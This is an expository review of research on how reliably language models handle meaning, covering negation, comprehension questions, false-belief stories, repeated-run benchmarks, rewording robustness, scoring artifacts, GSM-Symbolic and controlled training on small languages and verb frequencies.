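A correct preference between two sentences can also come from the wrong words. Hénot-Mortier's *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (2024) tested 107 pairs of opposites. People more readily take "not tall" to mean short than "not short" to mean tall. "He is not tall. She too is short" should therefore sound better than "He is not short. She too is tall", because "too" implies that the two people are alike.

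GPT-2, BERT and XLNet found sentences of the first type less surprising overall, as people should, while RoBERTa showed no significant difference. If GPT-2 had drawn the inference, the right sentence should have been less surprising at the second adjective. But negative adjectives such as "short" were more surprising there than positive ones such as "tall", which favours the wrong sentence. The right sentence was less surprising overall only because the same difference was larger at the first adjective, before there was anything to infer. For example, if "short" is 3 bits more surprising than "tall" after "not" and 1 bit more surprising at the end, the right sentence is 2 bits less surprising overall without any inference. Negative adjectives are rarer on average, and Hénot-Mortier suspects that GPT-2 relied heavily on frequency.

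In more recent tests, models' accuracy still depends on how a sentence expresses negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) finds that models handle negation better when it is part of a word, as in "unhappy". Such comparisons need carefully chosen words, since "not unhappy" and "happy" don't mean quite the same thing to people either.

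### Who was kissed?

Questions about a short text test meaning more directly. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions about who did what to whom. In one text, Steve hugged Molly and "Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is "no". Seven chat models from 2023 and early 2024 answered each question six times, three times freely and three times when told to use one word. Four hundred people each answered half of the questions, three times per question.

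As a group, the models' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. GPT-4 was the most accurate at 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. People were right about 90% of the time and rarely changed their answers. Gemini was among the most consistent models, but it often repeated the same wrong answer. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models lack a real understanding of language.

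Some of the researchers who had disputed the group's earlier study of grammar then re-examined this one. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), they argue that the original comparison overstated people's comprehension and understated the models'. They gave the questions to 120 new participants. Those who could look back at the text while answering scored 85.2%, and those who saw the question only after the text disappeared scored 73.0%. A 2025 preprint of the paper, by Goldberg and colleagues, gives 76% for Falcon and 81% for GPT-4, both between the two human scores.

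Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because listeners normally can't replay a sentence. But the models had the whole text available, so people who can reread are the closer comparison for testing whether models can work out who kissed whom. The 73% mainly shows that the questions strain human memory, which undermines the original description of them as minimally complex.

The new participants who could reread also scored about five points below the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two easy attention checks, which they believe the original average included, but Dentella and colleagues say their analyses excluded them. The checks were about 5% of the questions, so even perfect answers to them would raise a score of 85.2% only to 85.9%.

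The re-examination provides stronger evidence that the models' scores were too low. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge the 840 longer answers from the original study, and counted a marking as an error if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 answers marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, which raises the models' accuracy on the longer answers by about 16 percentage points. One answer marked wrong was that Andrew "was laughed at by Molly", exactly as in the text. But for about 38% of the answers, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed on a verdict, so the true score remains uncertain.

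Llama 2 did much better when judged by its probabilities than by its written answers. It gave the correct choice of "Yes" or "No" the higher probability on all 40 questions. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, answered every question correctly when Rakshit and colleagues tested them in December 2025. The questions had been public for some time, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training, but the original finding no longer describes the best models.

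The choice of verb explains some of the remaining differences between questions. Forty per cent of the questions ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. If Molly kissed Donna, a reader could naturally suppose that Donna kissed Molly back, but the answer key counts that as an error. People did worse on these questions, as did Bard and Gemini, and Llama 2 was less certain of its correct answers. A model that handles "deceived" but fails when "kissed" replaces it may therefore be making an inference that people also make.

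### What Anna can see

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them stories in which a character is misled. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. Asked what Anna loves eating, the reader should answer jam, because she has seen only the label. GPT-4 solved about 90% of such stories. If the container is transparent, the answer should change because Anna can see the ice cream, but GPT-3.5 still strongly favoured jam when the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested this version.

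A failure like this could mean that the model merely recognizes a familiar type of story, or that it follows most of the reasoning but misses one step. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested for a missing step by stating one inference at a time in the story. They used 14 stories and sampled 20 answers to each. The last two changes came later, when the researchers could no longer use the same version of GPT-3.5.

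| Change to the story with a transparent container | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what it says | – | 27% |
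| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models consistently favoured the label in the unchanged story. Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at it helped, but GPT-4 improved greatly only when it was also told that she recognized the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it.

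The last two rows test simpler explanations for the gain. "Recognizes what it says" makes the story just as long but directs attention to the label, and accuracy falls to 27%, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. "Visualizes what is inside" also mentions Anna's thoughts and the contents, and accounts for about half of the improvement over the unchanged story. Some of GPT-4's success may come from the extra reference to the contents rather than from the missing inference.

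Pi and colleagues argue that superficial matching alone can't explain these results, since their edited stories are no closer to the familiar version than Ullman's were. But a reader with a robust grasp of other minds wouldn't need to be told that Anna recognizes ice cream when she sees it. Without any added explanation, GPT-4 got one of the 14 stories right every time but averaged only 14% on the others. People have had trouble with transparent containers too, so judging the models fairly would require testing people on the same edited stories.

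Newer models that reason before answering fail less often on altered stories, but they still fail on some. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models got only two kinds of alteration completely wrong. In one of these, a Claude model called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the answer that fits the familiar version. This looks like the pattern matching that Ullman suspected, but the paper argues that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Stating in the story what the character can see, as Pi and colleagues did, would help test that explanation.

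## Repeated runs and near-identical questions in current models

The best current models nearly always answer an easy question correctly when asked once, but they still make mistakes when asked it several times or in several slightly different versions. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures both weaknesses at once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models, including recent ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

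Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark, has 544 short prompts in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one prompt, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the families include pictures and 57 use only text.

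### Questions that had already caused an error

Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes by AI models that people had posted on social media. From these and other easy questions, they listed 23 narrow skills, such as basic arithmetic and obeying an instruction to avoid something, and wrote new seed questions for each. A seed had to be easy to explain and to solve by common sense, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. In May and June 2026, five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each candidate four times, and a seed qualified only if at least one of those 20 answers was wrong.

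The scores therefore describe questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and models are probably more reliable on easy questions. But the condition is fairly weak, because a seed could qualify through a single chance error. If all five models answered a question correctly 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would still be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes on these questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, although at least three of four raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. The best models scored higher on single attempts, so a model that occasionally misses one of these questions isn't necessarily less reliable than a person. Single attempts don't measure how often a person would get all four versions right every time.

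### Right at least once and right every time

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt correctly with probability p and starts afresh in every run. Two measures describe what happens over k runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If each answer has a probability of p = 0.8 of being right, four independent runs give a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%. More runs raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so the same model can look almost perfect or quite unreliable depending on which measure is used.

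Researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. DeepMind ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. If c of six answers are right, the usual estimate of pass^4 is the share of all possible groups of four answers that contain no error:

pass^4 ≈ C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n, so C(6, 4) is 15. A prompt answered correctly in all six runs scores 15/15, and one wrong answer lowers the score by two-thirds, to 5/15.

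A model that answers a prompt correctly on every run may still fail it later. If it fails 5% of the time, it has a 74% chance of getting through six runs without an error. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that estimating very rare failures precisely takes a prohibitive number of runs. These failures can matter a great deal in practice, since a system that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time.

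The main score in the DeepMind benchmark, family pass^4, covers all four prompts in a family. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of success on each of them,

family pass^4 = p₁⁴ × p₂⁴ × p₃⁴ × p₄⁴

A model needs 16 correct answers to earn credit, though the name could suggest only four, one for each prompt. Faisal states that the model must succeed in four attempts at each of the four prompts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news report, also refers to answering correctly 16 times in a row. Kelly and colleagues' description is consistent with this, requiring success "across both repeated runs and closely related variants".

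The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

All of the top five scored 100% on the more generous measure, family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one right answer out of 16 is enough, the formula is

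family pass@4 = 1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]⁴

On this reading, a model could score 100% even if it always failed one of the four prompts. If it needed at least one right answer to every prompt, a perfect score would show that it could solve them all. The difference matters to the argument that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently.

### Whether the errors are spread evenly

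A lower score on family pass^4 than on single attempts is expected, because even rare errors add up over many answers. For comparison, a model with a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly and independent errors would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴) and 16 in a row right 61.4% of the time (0.97¹⁶).

The interpretation of the 85.8% therefore depends on how many answers the measure requires. Because it requires 16, the models scored far higher than evenly spread errors would predict, so their errors must cluster in relatively few families and leave the others free of errors. If it required only four, the score would be about what evenly spread errors predict, and there would be little reason to suspect that particular families caused trouble.

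The size of the clusters follows from the same figures. At 97% accuracy, the 16 answers in a family contain 16 × 0.03 = 0.48 errors on average. The top five models failed 14.2% of families, so a failed family contained about 0.48 / 0.142 = 3.4 wrong answers, compared with 1.2 if errors had been evenly spread. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 4.6 wrong answers per failed family, where evenly spread errors would also have produced 1.2.

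A model would give about four wrong answers if it always failed one prompt and always solved the other three, or if it failed two of the prompts half the time. The first would be a failure tied to a particular variant. The next table shows that the published scores can barely separate these patterns. In both columns, the model has trouble with 12% of families and solves the rest every time.

| Measure | One prompt always wrong | Two prompts wrong half the time |
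|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 97% | 97% |
| Family pass^4 | 88% | 88% |
| Pass^4, averaged over single prompts | 97% | 94% |
| Pass@4, averaged over single prompts | 97% | 99.6% |

In the first pattern, repeating a prompt never changes the result, and the model has a gap in its abilities. In the second, results vary by chance between runs, but only on certain prompts. Scores for individual prompts in the last two rows would distinguish these patterns. Errors that cluster in a few families rule out a small, uniform risk of error on every question, but they don't show that the model lacks a rule.

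### Pictures and text

Much of the unreliability comes from visual perception rather than language. A model may understand a question perfectly and still misjudge the colour of a letter on a neon sign. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. In Rojas's breakdown, mistakes about position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

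Picture prompts were 58% of the total, so errors were less concentrated than the 73% figure might suggest. If visual errors can occur only on picture prompts, the error rate on those prompts was at least about twice the rate on text prompts.

Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning before the answer helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. Longer reasoning gives a model no new information, so its benefit on text suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

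Zhou (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, gave 100 text-only programming problems to 16 models, with two prompt templates and five runs of each problem. The average share of successful runs exceeded the share of problems solved every time by up to 17.8 percentage points. Some closely matched models changed places when Zhou ranked them by the stricter measure.

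These gaps also suggest that errors cluster on particular problems. A model that solved every problem with the same 80% probability would solve only 33% of them five times in a row, a gap of 47 points. For any success rate between about 18% and 95%, errors spread evenly across problems would produce a gap larger than 17.8 points. The clustering is less surprising here than in DeepMind's benchmark, because some programming problems are harder than others.

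Rewording a prompt can show whether a model failed because the problem is hard or because the wording was unlucky. *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency* (2025) compares giving a model the same prompt k times with giving it k equivalent versions once each. On a commonly used benchmark, the equivalent versions were more likely to produce at least one success.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model solves one version of a problem 90% of the time and an equivalent version 10% of the time. Two attempts at the same version succeed at least once with probability 0.99 for the first version and 0.19 for the second, an average of 0.59. One attempt at each version succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If both versions were equally hard, switching between them would gain nothing. The advantage of switching is evidence that some failures depend on the wording and not just on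 the problem or on chance.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence directly in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, running 23 models on three existing benchmarks and two reworded versions of each. A Llama 3.3 model produced one version by replacing words with synonyms, and the other by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive, while keeping the words. The tested models always chose the most probable next word, which removes most of the variation between runs.

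The largest effect was on MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, and changing the structure lowered it by 1.64. The last column below shows the loss from synonyms as a share of each model's original lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from synonyms | Loss from structure | Share of lead lost to synonyms |
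|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 points | 2.4 points | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 points | 2.1 points | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 points | 1.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 1.7 points | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 0.8 points | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.7% | 0.9 points | 0.1 points | – |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't consistently more robust, and that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. The first conclusion is partly an effect of how the losses are measured. The smallest models lost little because they were already guessing, while the better models tended to lose a slightly smaller share of their lead over guessing.

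The second conclusion depends on whether the synonyms preserved the meaning of the questions. One original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, the answer is "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Homeostatic regulation" has become "Equilibrium regulation". Because "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, even a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new version. If a model did worse on it, that would not show a weakness in the model's English.

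The results are consistent with the rewriting having damaged some of the questions. If it had made a fixed share of them unanswerable, every model would have lost about that share of its margin above chance. Among the 21 models that scored well above chance, the loss was always between 15% and 24%. Real dependence on familiar words could produce a similar pattern, so only testing people on both versions could show how much of the loss comes from the models rather than from damaged questions. The structural changes don't alter technical terms, so the 1.64-point drop is a safer estimate of how much harmless rewording lowers scores.

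### Edits checked by people

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) took more care over their edits. They made small changes to questions from six tasks, including judging whether a review is positive, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and solving maths problems. The changes included typing errors ("evryone loves dogs"), passives ("dogs are loved by everyone") and negation ("no one loves dogs"). For the four classification tasks, four people checked each edited item and chose its correct answer without seeing the original one. Otmakhova and colleagues dropped items that had become ambiguous. They did the final checks for the maths and instruction-following tasks themselves.

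They measured instability with a score they call unrobustness:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

N is the number of items. For each item, o is 1 if the model answered the original correctly and 0 if it didn't, and m is the same for the edited version. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original questions right. After the edit, it misses five of those 80 but gets five right that it had missed before. Its accuracy is still 80%, but U is 10. U detects changes that don't show up in average accuracy, like those *perturber* found when it swapped easily confused words.

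A change in U can also reflect chance rather than sensitivity to wording, because sampled answers vary between runs even when the questions stay the same. Researchers who sample answers at random should therefore measure how much U changes between two runs of the original questions, and compare the change for the edited questions with that.

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, as well as older networks such as BERT. Fluent changes of syntax, style and especially negation generally caused more trouble than typing errors. Larger models were more robust only to superficial changes, and the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were less robust than ordinary ones on some tasks. The effects varied greatly between tasks. In labeling people, places and organizations, changes to names and cultural references had the largest effect. These changes helped more often than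 they hurt, but improvements also count as instability under U.

Otmakhova and colleagues also found that a model's ability to write with a linguistic feature did not predict how well it handled that feature in a question. For example, a model that can produce a double negative on request may still misread one. This mismatch resembles the weak agreement Song and colleagues found between probabilities and direct answers, though the tests are very different.

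### Small changes that should change the answer

A model should ignore a change of wording only if the meaning stays the same. A model that never changed its answer would look perfectly stable on synonyms but would miss the difference between "everyone loves dogs" and "no one loves dogs".

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports this opposite kind of failure. The study began with 30 moral scenarios on which earlier research had found close agreement between people and a language model. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, and found the same agreement on the original wording. It then made small wording changes that altered what the scenarios described. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted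 ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. People also objected to traps for stray cats but accepted traps for rats.

One explanation is that the original scenarios, or similar ones, were in the training data, and the models responded to the familiar story and overlooked the new word. The same may be true of the stories about transparent containers. But a moral rating has no correct answer apart from what people say, and people disagree about morality more than about grammar. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these models in place of human participants, which is the study's purpose, than evidence that the models cannot tell "rightfully" from "wrongfully". Asking them directly whether the prisoners were guilty would test whether they can. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

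### When the scoring causes the inconsistency

Researchers have often attributed inconsistency to models when it came from their own scoring of the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, for example by numbering the options instead of lettering them, but left the question unchanged.

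Researchers first scored multiple-choice questions with a common method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemma 2 instead wrote out its answer and a Gemini model judged whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

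The ranking of the models also became more stable. Across pairs of templates, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means both templates rank the models in the same order. A model that would have written "the second option" can score badly when a program checks only the probability of "B", and a different template may remove the problem.

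Careful rule-based marking can work as well as marking by a model. On a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that could recognize different ways of writing the same expression, and rankings were equally stable under either method, with an average correlation of 0.96. In a test by Kostić and colleagues that required models to find an answer in a passage, synonym substitutions lowered GPT-4.1 nano's score by 5.3 points when the answer had to match exactly, but by only 2.1 points on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but some of the exact-match drop probably comes from correct answers worded differently.

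A model that marks answers could also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this by giving a judge five similarly worded sets of instructions for scoring the same answer. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of only comparing each answer with a correct one. They also repeated the science test with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got nearly the same results. Human markers largely agreed with the Gemini judge.

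The human marking also limits Hua and colleagues' conclusion that modern models are robust. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, even with human marking and with the model always choosing the most probable next word.

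| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |

Gemma 2's result changed between templates on 14% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, but gains and losses cancelled out, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. The low figure for graduate-level science is easier to explain, because a model that is guessing may well guess differently after a small change. Scoring therefore explains most of the variation in averages and rankings, but results on individual questions are still unstable.

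*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models on a random sample of prompts with the same meaning instead of a single prompt, and gives a way to estimate how many a study needs. This would make averages more trustworthy, but a researcher who wants to know which questions a model can answer would still have to look at the results for each question.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

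Even when researchers generate many versions of a question, they can change more than they intend to. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from the grade-school maths word problems in GSM8K and filled them with new names and numbers to create GSM-Symbolic. They reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. The argument is appealing because a person who can work out the cost of 4 apples should also be able to work out the cost of 7.

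Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-evaluated 20 models with downloadable weights. Their analysis allowed for differences between questions, because a model's results on versions of the same question are not independent evidence. With the original prompt format, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 could have dropped by too little for the test to detect, but their results don't support the claim that all models do worse.

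The new questions also contained larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. At one cut-off, the share of numbers below it differed by 12 percentage points between the original and the new questions. Working out the cost of 83 apples takes the same reasoning as for 4, but the multiplication is harder. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

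They also found that the models with significant changes failed in different ways. Some lost track of which number belonged to which quantity, and others had trouble with arithmetic or with doing two things at once. Losing track of the quantities comes closest to a failure of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the model has to apply the same relation to whatever numbers fill the slots. A multiplication error would lower the score just as much without being evidence of that failure.

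## Networks trained under controlled conditions

Companies rarely disclose exactly what text their models learned from. When a commercial model answers a question correctly, outsiders often can't tell whether it worked out the answer or had already seen it. When it gets an unusual verb wrong, they can't tell how often that verb appeared in its training text. Researchers who train a network themselves know which words and structures it has seen. They can also remove some of these from the training text, train another network on the rest, and compare the two to find what caused an error, not just what tends to accompany it. But these networks are far smaller than commercial ones.

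### Learning a small language from examples

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used this approach to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a transformer on made-up languages like this one:

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | a red, green, blue or yellow disc | dax = red |
| fep | repeats the disc before it three times | dax fep = red, red, red |
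| blicket | puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it | wif blicket dax = green, red, green |
| kiki | swaps everything before it with everything after it | dax kiki lug = blue, red |

The rules can combine. In "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", "kiki" applies last. The part before it, "dax blicket zup", gives red, yellow, red. The part after it, "zup fep", gives three yellow discs. Swapping the two parts gives yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red.

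The learner gets 14 phrases with their answers and then has to interpret new phrases. One colour word, here "zup", appears in the examples only by itself. To interpret "zup fep", the learner has to apply the rule for "fep" to a word that never appeared with it.

Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 of these languages at random. For each one, the network received the examples and a new phrase as a single long input, and training adjusted its parameters to make the correct discs more probable. The parameters stayed fixed after training, so the network had to infer any new language from the examples in its input, much as a chat model does when a prompt contains a few solved problems. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality because it trains the network to learn new languages rather than a single one.

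Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the language in the table, with the words and colours reassigned at random for each person. The participants learned the operations in stages, with feedback, and could still see the examples when they interpreted ten new phrases. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. The most systematic network got every phrase right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled its answers at random, it was right 82.4% of the time. Some of its mistakes resembled people's, partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people make them.

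Lake and Baroni conclude that they have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also tried the method on SCAN, an existing test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. On commands that used a verb the network had seen only once, the error rate fell from 99% with ordinary training to 0.2%. But the network failed every command in a part of the test that required answers longer than any in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method doesn't prepare a network for problems unlike those it has practised.

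### One hundred new phrases

Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures even on the kind of problem the network had been trained on. They tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so it could not be imitating human mistakes. They kept the original examples, used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new phrases, and tested each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The choice of which word names which colour is arbitrary, so it should make no difference.

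The network solved 51 of the phrases under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. Ten phrases picked at random would have had only about a 5% chance of including none of the 25 it never solved, so Lake and Baroni's ten phrases were probably easier than most.

One of the difficult phrases was "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". It has the same pattern as "red surround green after green thrice", with yellow in place of green. The network solved the phrase when "zup" replaced "dax". The table shows its answers to the difficult version across all assignments, first with the examples in their original order and then with them shuffled.

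| Answer | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46% | 64% |
| Would be correct if the words were grouped differently | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong however the words are grouped | 30% | 14% |

The contrast between the two phrases is weak evidence, because an answer with only yellow discs looks the same in any order. The effect of colour is harder to explain away, because the rules treat yellow and green alike. With the original order of examples, accuracy on the difficult phrase was 62% when green was the colour shown only by itself, but 16% when yellow was.

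Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times "fep" repeats a disc. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers, which were rarer in training. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or to "repeat" it once, which means leaving it unchanged. A limit on answer length could explain the failure with nine but not the failure with one. The network couldn't even copy an answer already among its examples when the rule fell outside the range. A new network trained without rules that produce four discs couldn't reliably learn such rules either, although its training included rules that produce fewer discs and rules that produce more.

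### Possible replies

Brenden Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be causing the failures. Shuffling them raised accuracy from 16% to 41% when yellow was the colour shown only by itself, but it didn't remove the failures. The network had also seen its examples in shuffled order throughout training. A learner that had worked out the rules would not depend on their order.

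Another reply is that people might fail too. Nobody has tested people on the new phrases, and people broke the rules in about a fifth of their answers to the original ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that people might find the new phrases hard, but doubt that anyone who understood "three times" and "five times" would be unable to learn "four times". They are probably right, though this needs an experiment. It would also be surprising if people did much worse with yellow discs than with green ones.

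The network's failures are limited evidence about current language models, because it has only about 1.4 million parameters and was trained only on these languages. The only comparison with a large model is an old result that Goodale and Mascarenhas cite from Lake and Baroni's supplementary material, in which GPT-4 scored 58% on the task. The new tests mainly undermine the claim that this training method makes a network systematic. Other researchers are already applying the method beyond language, as *Compositional-ARC* (2025) does with abstract spatial reasoning.

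Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, criticise the same work on different grounds. During training, Lake and Baroni had tested the network on 200 languages that they counted as new. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of these used sets of operations that had already occurred in training under different names. The network could therefore have memorised the sets of operations and worked out only what each word stood for. This criticism doesn't apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had excluded its set of operations from training under every assignment of words and colours.

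Woydt and colleagues also asked a network each question ten times and found success rates of 41%, 52% and 54% on the three languages where it did worst. In one of these, it confused "twice" with "thrice", although the examples were enough to tell them apart. Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version trained on human-like errors, so it may have learned to make some of these mistakes.

### How often a network sees a verb

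Dyck languages give the experimenter complete control, but they leave out the very uneven word frequencies of real text. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) changed those frequencies directly. They trained their own versions of BERT on English Wikipedia, about 2.3 billion words and punctuation marks, and tested them on subject–verb agreement.

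Some of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". In these, BERT chose the wrong verb form 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in a training sentence, and 17.6% of the time when they had not. BERT had clearly learned something more general than which subjects go with which verb forms, because a network that had only memorised those pairings would have performed at chance on unseen pairs, with an error rate of 50%.

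It was also much more accurate on common forms. It made errors in 2.2% of the nonsense sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the incorrect one, and in 62.5% when the reverse was true. But forms that are frequent compared with their competitors also tend to be frequent overall, so these figures could not show whether relative or overall frequency mattered.

Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, deleted every sentence containing them from the training data, and put back a fixed number. In one set of experiments, the singular and plural forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times each. Errors declined steadily as the number rose, and the networks needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. In another set, one form always occurred 100 or 1,000 times while the frequency of the other varied. The more often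 the competing form occurred, the more often the network chose it by mistake. A verb's rarity and the frequency of the competing form therefore cause errors independently. These effects are a likely cause of the lower scores on unlikely verbs that Newman and colleagues found in ready-made models.

A rough calculation shows how a verb form's frequency can lead a network to choose it wrongly. "Combat" occurs 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. If a network simply combined a form's overall frequency with the evidence from the subject, "combat" would start with an advantage of log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits. The evidence from a singular subject would have to favour "combats" by more than 6.7 bits for the network to choose it.

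The two kinds of error seem to arise differently. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from BERT's internal values whether a verb was singular or plural. Like BERT, the classifiers did badly on rare verbs, which suggests that BERT had learned the agreement rule but put some of those verbs in the wrong category. When one form of a verb was much more common than the other, the classifiers did no worse, but BERT still tended to choose the common form. The experiment doesn't show whether the form's frequency overrode the rule or whether BERT had no rule for those verbs.

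These results can be reconciled with White and Arase's finding that very rare words hardly reduced newer models' accuracy on agreement. A word at the lower end of White and Arase's rarest group, with 0.016 occurrences per million words, would appear about 37 times in Wei and colleagues' training text and about 16,000 times in a trillion words. A large model's training text may therefore contain many examples of a word that readers rarely see. If this explanation is right, a shortage of examples should cause few agreement errors in current models, but a large imbalance between two forms could still cause them, since adding more text doesn't correct the imbalance.

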